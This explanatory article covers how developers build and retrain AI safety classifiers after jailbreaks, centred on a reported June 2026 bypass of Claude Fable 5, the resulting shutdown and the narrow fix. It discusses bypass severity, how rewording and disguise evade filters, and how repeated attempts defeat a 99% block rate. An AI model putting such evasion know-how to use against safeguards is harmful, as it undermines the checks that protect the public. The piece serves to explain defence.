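# How developers harden AI safety classifiers in stages after a bypass is found

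## What a safety classifier is and what counts as a bypass

Companies use safety classifiers, among other safeguards, to guard against misuse of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A safety classifier is a smaller trained model that reads a user's request or the large model's answer, scores the text for danger, and triggers a block if the score reaches a set level. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs such classifiers on its most capable public models. They cover cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the models' abilities into a competing product.

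A bypass, which most people in the field call a jailbreak, is a way of prompting an AI system to get an answer that its safeguards exist to block. Microsoft's threat intelligence team, as Kumari reports in *Explained*, defines it as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail. Repairing a classifier after a bypass is awkward because its behaviour comes from training. The developer can't add an entry to it, as they could with a blocklist of forbidden words or files.

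Most published figures on how well classifiers work come from developers who measured their own systems, especially Anthropic. These figures deserve the same caution as any company's claims about its own product.

### The path of a request

The safety checks on Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, cover more than the message a user types. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they also cover memory from earlier conversations, uploaded files, web search results and content from connected services. Text that the user never wrote, and perhaps never read, can therefore cause a block.

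*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic arrangement, which they built at Anthropic. An input classifier scores the incoming prompt. If the score is too high, the system blocks the prompt before the model writes anything. Otherwise the model starts to answer, and an output classifier scores the answer after each token (a word or a piece of one). The system stops the answer as soon as that score is too high. The user may already have seen part of the answer, and Anthropic's guide for software developers, *Refusals and fallback*, advises discarding such partial answers.

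After blocking a request, the system can refuse it or fall back, which means sending it to a less capable model. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), reported at the launch of Fable 5 that higher-risk queries went to Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the dangerous ones. Anthropic later moved biology and chemistry requests to the newer Opus 5 and kept Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. Users of the Claude apps see a notice that the model has changed. Developers who build on Anthropic's programming interface have to turn on fallback themselves, and Anthropic recommends no fallback model for some categories of request, so those refusals stand. The weaker model has its own safeguards, and if they also block the request, the user has to edit the message and try again.

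Some systems check traffic in two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic design in which a lightweight check screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. The first check does not block anything itself. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged about 5.5% for the second stage. According to the same researchers, OpenAI's systems also have two tiers, but the first is a fast filter that looks for sensitive topics rather than bypass attempts.

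### Trained refusals and monitoring after the event

Developers also train the large model itself to decline dangerous requests. To users, these refusals can look much like classifier blocks, but they come from a different part of the system. When a classifier blocks a request, the large model might have answered it. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes the two for developers, with a label that shows which classifier caused a block.

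Sharma and colleagues measured how much safety training and classifiers each contribute. They took a random tenth of the prompts that hired attackers had written against a guarded model and ran them against several versions of the system. A model with no safety training produced the forbidden content in about 16% of cases, and safety training lowered that only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%, so most of the reduction against these determined attackers came from the classifiers. The researchers suggest that the rate was low even without safety training because the attackers had often reworded their questions so heavily that the model no longer gave the answer they wanted. The comparison probably understates how much safety training helps against people who ask directly, since these prompts came from people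 trying hard to get around refusals.

Monitoring happens later, on stored logs. Anthropic announced with Fable 5 that it would keep all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that are spread over many requests and appear harmless when each request is viewed alone. Monitoring cannot retract an answer already sent, but it can reveal a technique the classifiers missed, which the developer can then train against. Another layer, access control, determines who may use a model.

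### How developers train a classifier

To train a classifier, developers collect texts, label each one as harmful or harmless, and adjust the model until its scores match the labels. The boundary between allowed and blocked requests comes from these examples rather than a written rule. This is true even for requests that resemble none of the examples, which is why many bypasses are possible.

Good examples are scarce, because few people write detailed requests for help with weapons and fewer still label them. Sharma and colleagues got around this by generating the examples from a constitution, a set of written rules on allowed and blocked content. Their chemistry rules list explaining high-school chemistry as harmless and acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful. From such rules the procedure runs roughly as follows:

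1. A language model without safety training writes requests across all the categories, and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any accidental refusals.
2. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known bypasses, while keeping the meaning.
3. A language model, given descriptions of known bypass techniques, invents further attacks.
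4. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text, so that the classifier does not learn to block everything with a chemical in it.
5. They train the classifier on the whole collection.

The output classifier poses an extra difficulty. The label belongs to a complete answer, but the classifier has to decide while the answer is still coming out. So the researchers trained it to predict the final label from every partial answer along the way, by minimising

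$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and *p* is the classifier's estimate after the first *T′* of *T* tokens. The term inside the sum, binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the true label. The other term, weighted by λ, is the usual penalty for poor next-word prediction and helps limit overfitting. During training, the researchers gradually replace the current estimate with the highest one so far in the answer. This matches how the system runs in practice, where one high score ends the answer.

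A classifier can use more labels than harmful and harmless. Anthropic trains Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work such as penetration testing (authorised break-ins that test a defence), low-risk work such as finding flaws that other tools already find, and benign tasks such as debugging. The company intends to block everything prohibited or high-risk. It also blocks a large fraction of low-risk work, for reasons related to classification error.

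### Thresholds and errors

The classifier blocks any request that scores at or above a set threshold. Its errors are either false positives (harmless requests it blocks) or false negatives (harmful requests it lets through). For a given classifier, lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Developers of high-risk models often set it low on purpose and accept a safety margin, meaning they also block some requests that are probably harmless.

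Anthropic's evaluation of its early chemical-weapons classifiers gives a sense of the numbers. Sharma and colleagues tested the guarded model on 5,681 bypass attempts, built with techniques that the classifiers' training had left out, and on 5,000 ordinary conversations from Claude's website. The attack success rate, the share of bypass attempts that obtain the blocked content, was 4.4% according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, against 86% without classifiers. Refusals on the ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points. Turned into counts, those percentages come to roughly this:

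| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass attempts | 5,431 | 250 (false negatives) | 5,681 |
| Ordinary conversations | 19 (false positives) | 4,981 | 5,000 |

The 19 refusals are in addition to those the model would have made anyway. Some may have been correct, because the conversations were a random sample of traffic and could have included harmful requests. At the same rate, a million conversations would result in 3,800 extra refusals.

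The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most bypass attempts while staying under fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed the refusal rate on a public collection of multi-turn chats to rise by at most half a percentage point. An earlier prototype, built without such limits, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website. An improved version for the same subject area refused about 1.74% and let fewer of the recorded attacks through, although nobody had yet attacked that version directly. Adjusting a threshold trades false positives against missed attacks, but better training data can reduce both.

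Neither can eliminate all errors. Anthropic concedes that high-risk security work differs from crime mainly in who does it and with whose permission, and a classifier that receives only text often cannot determine either.

The attack success rate needs more care than the other terms because it depends on what graders count as success. An attack can get past the classifiers and still fail if the model refuses or gives a poor answer. Disguising a request often makes the model worse at answering it. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one bypass technique and to 49% under another. Grading standards also differ. In a public contest that Sharma and colleagues ran, an answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but in their automated tests, covering a quarter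 of the relevant topics could be enough. Attack success rates are comparable only if the attempts and the grading were the same, which is almost never the case across companies.

### Minor, narrow and universal bypasses

Bypasses vary widely in how much they let through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts them into three groups. To illustrate the differences, suppose a crossword website runs an assistant that must never give away solutions. As a precaution, its classifier also blocks most requests for hints.

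- A minor bypass unlocks only requests that were probably harmless in the first place. A user finds a phrasing that gets a hint out of the assistant, but never a solution.
- A narrow bypass unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. A user gets the assistant to solve anagram clues, and the trick works on no other kind of clue.
- A universal bypass unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. One phrasing gets the solution to any clue in any puzzle.

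Anthropic rates narrow bypasses as typically low to moderate in severity, since the attacker can do only one thing with them. Developers worry most about universal bypasses. Sharma and colleagues explain why with the example of a novice who wants to build a weapon. The novice needs detailed help with many separate steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a bypass that works on one question in ten is of little use.

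The boundaries between these groups are less sharp than the names suggest. Sharma and colleagues call a bypass universal if it works reliably on the vast majority of queries in a subject and yields detailed answers. Their contest had ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports described an attack that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's, but nine described attacks that got answers to more than six, so those attacks were plainly not narrow. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, and in their results they reserve "universal" for all eight. A claim that nobody has found a universal bypass therefore depends on the threshold and on who was looking. In the paid contest on one of Cunningham and colleagues' intermediate systems, no attack met the threshold for universal,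 but experts working outside the contest, with automated tools and considerable effort, did find universal bypasses of that system.

Blocked content can also leak without the classifier being fooled. One report in the 2025 contest seemed to show a universal bypass until the researchers traced the leak to a programming error. The error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer, and retraining the classifier would not have fixed it.

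### Three kinds of response

A temporary measure is a quick restriction, such as suspending access or blocking more widely, that limits harm before the developer repairs the classifier. A narrow fix is a retrained or added classifier that targets one reported technique. A redesign changes what the classifiers see, how the developer combines them, or the rules behind their training examples.

These steps can overlap and need not run in order from quick to thorough. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a narrow fix for Fable 5 while the model was offline under a US export order. In biology, the company started with the widest possible blocking at launch, before any bypass had forced it to. Two months later, it rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier on new data to let more harmless requests through, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

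## The June 2026 bypass of Claude Fable 5 and its narrow fix

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 less than four days after its public release because of a dispute over one bypass. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. Almost everything known about that classifier comes from Anthropic. The two sides of the dispute never agreed on what would count as fixing the bypass.

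### The launch on 9 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that uses Anthropic's strongest models to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 was open to everyone, and only its safeguards kept the public from using the cyber capabilities of Mythos.

Anthropic warned customers at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests, CyberScoop reported. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. That figure covers all of Fable 5's classifiers, not only those for cybersecurity.

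The main evidence that the safeguards would hold was Anthropic's report that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal bypass. SecurityWeek attributes those hours to a bug bounty that rewarded outsiders for reporting problems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put the total at "thousands of hours", counting work by the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff.

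Narrower bypasses had already turned up before launch. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a private bug bounty drew 2,000 submissions but no successful bypass, and that an outside partner tried 30 published techniques without getting the model to comply with any single-message request for help with an attack. Other partners did find a handful of working bypasses. One partner, Trajectory Labs, put Fable's safeguards around the older Opus 4.8 and needed five days of repeated attempts with its own software to get that model to exploit a flaw in Firefox. The launch claim therefore covered only universal bypasses.

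### Amazon's report and the shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models through its cloud. While stress-testing Fable 5, Amazon researchers found a way to get it to do security work it should have declined, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

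At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

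There are conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Both sides agree that Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 p.m. from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, placing both models under export controls.

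The controls required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m. Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

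### What the bypass let through

Anthropic sent a copy of Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. According to her, the researchers tried the same tasks on Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, using open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws.

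On 12 June Anthropic said that it had seen a demonstration in which the technique identified a few minor, known flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, told Axios that this ability appeared to be what had alarmed the White House (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

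The added detail makes the episode harder to classify. Anthropic called the bypass minor and said it involved only routine defensive work. But the list of blocked and permitted uses that Anthropic published after the redeployment classifies exploit development as high-risk, and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. One of the outputs therefore seems to be something the classifiers should have blocked. In Anthropic's defence, security staff also write such demonstrations to confirm that a fix works, and this one concerned a single flaw.

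Anthropic's stronger argument was that Fable 5 had added nothing to what other models could already do. It reran the tasks on other models and said that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and its announcement does not describe the method, but security experts outside the company considered the result unsurprising. Stamos told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Mythos stands out for a different ability, working through an enormous body of code for hours and then writing complete, working attacks from what it finds. He said Amazon did not claim to have unlocked that ability. If Moussouris was right about who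 had read the report, Stamos knew its contents only second-hand.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this bypass did little harm, but weaker evidence about how much harm the same technique could have done. Testers can use code with known or planted flaws to check whether a block holds, but not to learn whether the technique would also have worked on flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic said the technique exposed no Mythos-level capability, but that statement is about what the researchers obtained, and officials were worried about what someone else might obtain.

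### Could Anthropic simply have fixed it?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, gave the administration's account in a post on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined to do either. Sacks said the government "reluctantly" imposed controls after that, and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic had patched the problem. Reece (2026) quotes him calling the fix "a reasonable safety request".

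Sacks based his argument on Anthropic's own warnings. The company had campaigned for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and had presented Fable's guardrails as making a model built on Mythos safe for the public. He reasoned that any hole in those guardrails was therefore serious, and that Anthropic was responsible for patching it, however small. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access, and accused the company of overconfidence. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible by demanding unhackable* also reports complaints from officials that Anthropic released Fable 5 before the government had set up the review body planned in a 2 June executive order, under which review was supposedly voluntary.

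This is partly right. Anthropic produced a classifier against the technique within about two and a half weeks, and Stamos said on 16 June that he believed the company had already made small adjustments. Anthropic could meet a request to block one reported technique.

By then, however, officials were also insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan. Many specialists in AI security say that every current model can be bypassed in some way and that no technical remedy is known. The Decoder made the same objection and pointed to OpenAI's warning that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, a related attack. Anthropic said on 12 June that perfect resistance was probably out of reach for every developer and that someone would probably find a universal bypass eventually. It argued that no company could release a new model if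 one narrow bypass justified a recall.

Much of the dispute was over whether "fix" meant blocking the known technique or guaranteeing that no other technique existed. A developer can train a classifier to do the first but cannot promise the second. It is unclear from public accounts which one officials demanded from Amodei on 12 June, and each side later described the demand in the way that suited it.

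Moussouris argued that even the reported behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". In her view, Amazon's researchers had obtained the kind of help defenders use to find flaws, repair them and check the repairs, so a classifier that blocks it also takes it away from defenders. Stamos argued that a coding model has to recognise flaws in code, or it will write insecure code itself. He wanted restrictions to apply only to complete working attacks, under written rules. He said that when the US aviation regulator grounds a Boeing aircraft, Boeing knows why and what it must do to get the aircraft flying again, but Anthropic had been told neither.

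Stamos also organised an open letter urging Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to end the controls. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes the letter's argument that Mythos-class models are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report. The letter is good evidence of how practitioners regard such capabilities in general, but it provides little evidence about this particular bypass.

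Politics complicated the technical argument. Anthropic had earlier refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and the administration had responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Brown (2026), in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, thought the export controls looked like retaliation, but Sacks denied any connection.

### The new classifier and the return on 1 July

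Anthropic's technical staff began meeting officials in Washington on Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

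In between, Anthropic had worked closely with the government to train what it calls an improved safety classifier, which targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Requests it blocks go to Opus 4.8, like other blocked cybersecurity requests. Anthropic has not said what examples it trained the classifier on, or whether it replaced an existing classifier or added another beside it. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt notice of significant bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research, so the classifier may not have been the only reason the controls ended.

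The choice of fallback model is odd because Anthropic's own tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user can get much the same answer from Opus 4.8, unless the older model's safeguards also block the request. For this behaviour, the fix therefore restored Anthropic's restriction on Fable 5 but kept little from an attacker. The fix could matter more if someone used the technique to look for flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

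Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The announcement does not give the number of attempts behind this figure. One successful bypass in 200 attempts and ten in 2,000 both give a block rate of 99.5%, but at the usual 95% confidence level, the true bypass rate could be as high as 2.8% in the smaller test and only about 0.9% in the larger one. The announcement does not specify how much the attempts differed from the prompts in Amazon's report, which matters because a classifier can do very well on close copies of its training examples and much worse on new wordings. It also gives no block rate for any other technique, or for the old classifiers against this one.

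Anthropic also gives no figure for the increase in false positives. It says that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that it will work to reduce these errors. The company's classifiers are not meant to block such work at all. Techzine agreed that the bypass was minor at most, but considered it practically guaranteed that the new version would frustrate users.

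On this evidence, Moussouris's prediction was half right. Anthropic could block the behaviour, at least in the form that Amazon reported, but the fix also disrupted some of the ordinary software work that she had wanted to protect. Without a false-positive rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much. Even a small increase in false positives could affect many people, because coding is such a common use of these models.

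The only outside assessment comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the phrase from Anthropic's announcement. CAISI does not appear to have published its own statement, and it may not have been free to do so. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* mentions reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

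CAISI has relevant experience. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that government testers found a range of vulnerabilities in earlier versions of its classifiers. But the praise, as Anthropic relays it, applies equally to the new safeguards and to the old ones, which Amazon's researchers had bypassed, so it doesn't show how much the new classifier helped.

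### What a 99% block rate means for repeated attempts

A block rate describes a single attempt, and an attacker can make many. If each attempt gets through with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With a block rate of exactly 99%, *p* is 0.01. Ten attempts then give a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, and a hundred attempts give about 63%. "Over 99%" could also mean something better, and the difference is large:

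| Share of attempts blocked | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

These figures hold only if the attempts are independent, which is unrealistic here. Suppose the classifier always misses the technique on one piece of code in a hundred and always catches it on the rest. Its overall block rate is still 99%, but a person who submits the same piece of code a hundred times has only a 1% chance of success, because every attempt has the same result as the first.

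Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose each attacker keeps to one task, and the leak rate *q* varies across tasks with an average of *p*. The average chance of at least one success is then 1 − E[(1 − *q*)ⁿ], where E is the average over tasks. Because (1 − *q*)ⁿ is a convex function of *q*, this chance cannot exceed the value in the table. At a 99% block rate, such attackers therefore have at most a 63% chance, on average, of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

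The table may be too optimistic about determined attackers, who learn from each block and change their approach. After enough changes, they are using a technique that the 99% figure does not describe. They can also return to a weak spot once they find it, so a first success may make later ones much easier.

Monitoring helps the developer stop repeated attempts. A person who makes a hundred attempts against a 99% block rate leaves about 99 blocked requests in the stored logs. That pattern is easy to spot, and Anthropic can ban the account long before the hundredth attempt. Bans are less effective against groups that control many accounts. Techzine mentions an allegation that the Chinese company Alibaba amassed tens of thousands of illicit accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

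The arithmetic also counts every leak as a success for the attacker. Anthropic disputes this, saying that in the very small fraction of cases where the model may still provide information, the answer is not detailed enough to help someone carry out a cyberattack. The company has not published examples or explained how it judged them. If it is right, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have a fair chance of getting an answer too vague to help, when Kimi K2.7 could have given a better one on the first try. The same leak rate would be far more worrying in a classifier that blocks a capability no other model has.

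### Claims of other bypasses

In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said that the other potential bypasses of Fable 5 disclosed to it, besides Amazon's, had produced either harmless answers or minor findings that gave no advantage specific to Mythos. It is not publicly known whether any of the other companies that called officials on 11 and 12 June had found their own bypass.

The most serious allegation was of actual misuse. The news site Semafor reported, from unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group of having gained access. Nolan summarises this as a suspicion that the group had used the bypass Amazon found, while Tom's Hardware summarises it as a suspicion that the group had reached Mythos, which could have happened by another route. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access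 to Mythos in their conversations about the bypass, and that Anthropic blocks use of its products from within China.

On 30 June Anthropic said that all bypasses of Fable 5 reported by then were minor and that nobody had found a universal one. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit suspected cyber bypasses for review. Anthropic rates the severity of each submission, and outsiders can rarely check these ratings because publishing a technique would also reveal it to attackers. This is partly why the company and its Glasswing partners began drafting a common severity scale.

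## Why adding to a blocklist differs from retraining a classifier

If Fable 5's safeguards had been a blocklist, Anthropic could have met the demand to fix the June bypass within minutes by adding the prompts in Amazon's report to it. The fix would have been exact and easy to check, but anyone could have defeated it by changing a few words. Retraining a classifier can also stop reworded versions, but nobody can predict exactly what else it will change.

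### The two repairs, defined

A blocklist has a set *B* of forbidden entries and usually a normaliser *n*, a fixed procedure that removes trivial differences such as capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces. It blocks a request *x* if

$$n(x) \in B$$

Many word filters instead block any text that contains an entry. What follows holds for them as well, except that each entry catches more.

A classifier blocks *x* if its score reaches the threshold τ:

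$$s(x;\theta) \ge \tau$$

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, the many millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

A developer repairs the blocklist by adding an entry *b*, which blocks every input *x* for which *n*(*x*) = *b*. No other verdict changes, so every input that was blocked before is still blocked.

To repair the classifier, the developer replaces θ with new parameters θ′. This can change verdicts in both directions:

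$$\text{gained} = \{x : s(x;\theta) < \tau \le s(x;\theta')\}$$

$$\text{lost} = \{x : s(x;\theta') < \tau \le s(x;\theta)\}$$

Neither set has a short description. The developer can find members only by running both versions on particular inputs and comparing the verdicts.

Changes spread like this because every verdict depends on the same parameters. Suppose the developer takes one small training step on a single harmful example, *x*₀. To a first approximation, the score of any other input *x* changes by

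$$\Delta s(x) \approx \eta\, c\; \nabla_\theta s(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta s(x_0;\theta)$$

where η is the size of the step and *c* is a positive number that grows with the classifier's error on *x*₀. The product of the two gradients is positive if the same parameter changes push both scores up. The score of *x* then rises along with that of *x*₀, which is how a classifier can learn to block rewordings that its training never included. If the product is negative, the score of *x* falls.

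Training on a harmful example raises the classifier's scores for similar inputs, and training on a harmless example lowers them. The harmless examples that keep false positives down can therefore also lower the score of a similar but harmful request below the threshold.

| | Adding entry *b* to a blocklist | Retraining a classifier from θ to θ′ |
|---|---|---|
| What it newly blocks | Inputs that match *b* | Any input whose score rises to τ or above |
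| Rewordings | Only those that the normaliser reduces to *b* | Often some, but nobody knows how many without testing |
| Earlier blocks | All remain | Some may disappear |
| Harmless use it catches | Harmless text that matches *b* | Harmless text that now scores too high, on any subject |
| Checking the effect | Complete, from the rule itself | Partial, from the inputs tested |

A developer can also harden a classifier without changing its weights θ, either by lowering the blocking threshold τ or by running a second classifier beside it and blocking a request if either score is too high. Both changes keep every earlier block and add new ones, but they also increase false positives. Anthropic's June classifier for Fable 5 could have reopened an old bypass if it replaced an existing classifier, but not if it was added to the existing ones and Anthropic left those unchanged.

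### A request with 9,765,625 phrasings

Suppose a user finds a sentence that gets the crossword assistant to give away a solution. Ten words in the sentence each have four synonyms that could replace them. "Reveal", for instance, could be "show", "give", "tell" or "share". With five choices for each of the ten words, the sentence has 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, phrasings with the same meaning.

A blocklist entry for the whole sentence covers one of the 9,765,625 phrasings. With a normaliser for capitals, punctuation and common misspellings, the entry also catches carelessly typed versions of that phrasing, but none of the others. An entry for the single word "reveal" covers a fifth of the phrasings. Listing all five choices for that word would cover every phrasing, but it would also block any other request to the assistant that contains "show" or "give".

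The developer could instead write a normaliser that replaces each synonym with one standard word. If the synonym table is complete, a single blocklist entry covers all the phrasings. If the table lacks one of the five choices for each word, the entry covers only 4¹⁰ of the 5¹⁰ phrasings.

| Repair | Phrasings covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for the whole sentence | 1 | 0.00001% |
| Same entry, synonym table with one gap per word | 1,048,576 | 10.7% |
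| Entry for one of the words | 1,953,125 | 20% |
| Whole-sentence entry, complete synonym table | 9,765,625 | 100% |
| Retrained classifier | Unknown before testing | Unknown before testing |

Even the complete table does nothing about a user who turns the sentence around, splits it over two messages or writes it in Welsh.

A classifier retrained on a few of the phrasings might catch nearly all of them, and the Welsh version too. It might instead learn an incidental feature, such as the length of the examples, and catch far fewer. If it misses 1%, 97,656 phrasings still work, and the user needs only one.

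In this small example, the developer could test every phrasing. At 1,000 requests a second, running all 9,765,625 phrasings through the classifier takes less than three hours. But a request with twenty such words has about 95 trillion phrasings, which would take about 3,000 years to test at the same speed. For realistic requests, developers have to test a sample, which limits what they can conclude about the phrasings they didn't test.

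### Tests of keyword filters and guard models

A recent test found that rewording attacks helps them get past pattern lists. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, put a filter of eight fixed text patterns in front of simulated chatbots and had a language model paraphrase the attacks without their telltale words. The filter's block rate fell by 15 percentage points in one category and 25 in another. The test was small, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

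People can try to evade a blocklist without using a language model. In March 2026, Microsoft blocked the mocking nickname "Microslop" on a chat server for users of its Copilot assistant. Users tried variations of the word, and the block soon disappeared, according to Windows Central's *Copilot Discord banned “Microslop” and instantly regretted it*.

But learned classifiers also miss disguised requests. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard, Meta's openly available classifier, on 100 plainly worded unsafe requests and on the same requests in three kinds of disguise. Llama Guard, whose training had not covered these disguises, detected 72% of the plain versions but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the disguised ones.

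The two kinds of filter also differ in which subjects they cover. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares three learned guard models with four filters that developers use to clean training text, including a blocklist. The four filters missed the categories that the guard models flagged most often: intellectual property, privacy and political speech. They also did not flag 2,948 sentences about representation and toxicity, subjects much closer to what such filters are meant to catch.

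Some of that gap reflects different aims rather than errors, and the guard models are an imperfect standard because they often disagree with one another. Llama Guard's agreement with the other two was 0.34 and 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the other two was about twice as high. Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy, which emphasizes privacy and intellectual property. Classifiers and blocklists both reflect the priorities of the people who labelled the examples or wrote the list.

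### How retraining can undo earlier protection

Catastrophic forgetting is a fall in a model's average performance on older material after training on new material. It is fairly easy to notice, because developers can track the average. A negative flip is harder to see. It is a single input that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate over *N* test inputs as

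$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i,\; \hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\big)$$

where *y* is the correct label, *ŷ* is the model's verdict, and the bold 1 counts an input if both conditions hold. For a harmful request, a negative flip is a lost block.

If an old classifier blocked 9,500 of 10,000 stored harmful requests and the new one blocks 9,700, the new one may have gained 350 blocks and lost 150. The 150 requests that now get through are a negative flip rate of 1.5%, but the overall block rate shows only a net improvement of 2 percentage points. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni et al., 2025) points out that the forgetting metric measures only the balance of losses and gains, so a model can have many negative flips and still show no forgetting.

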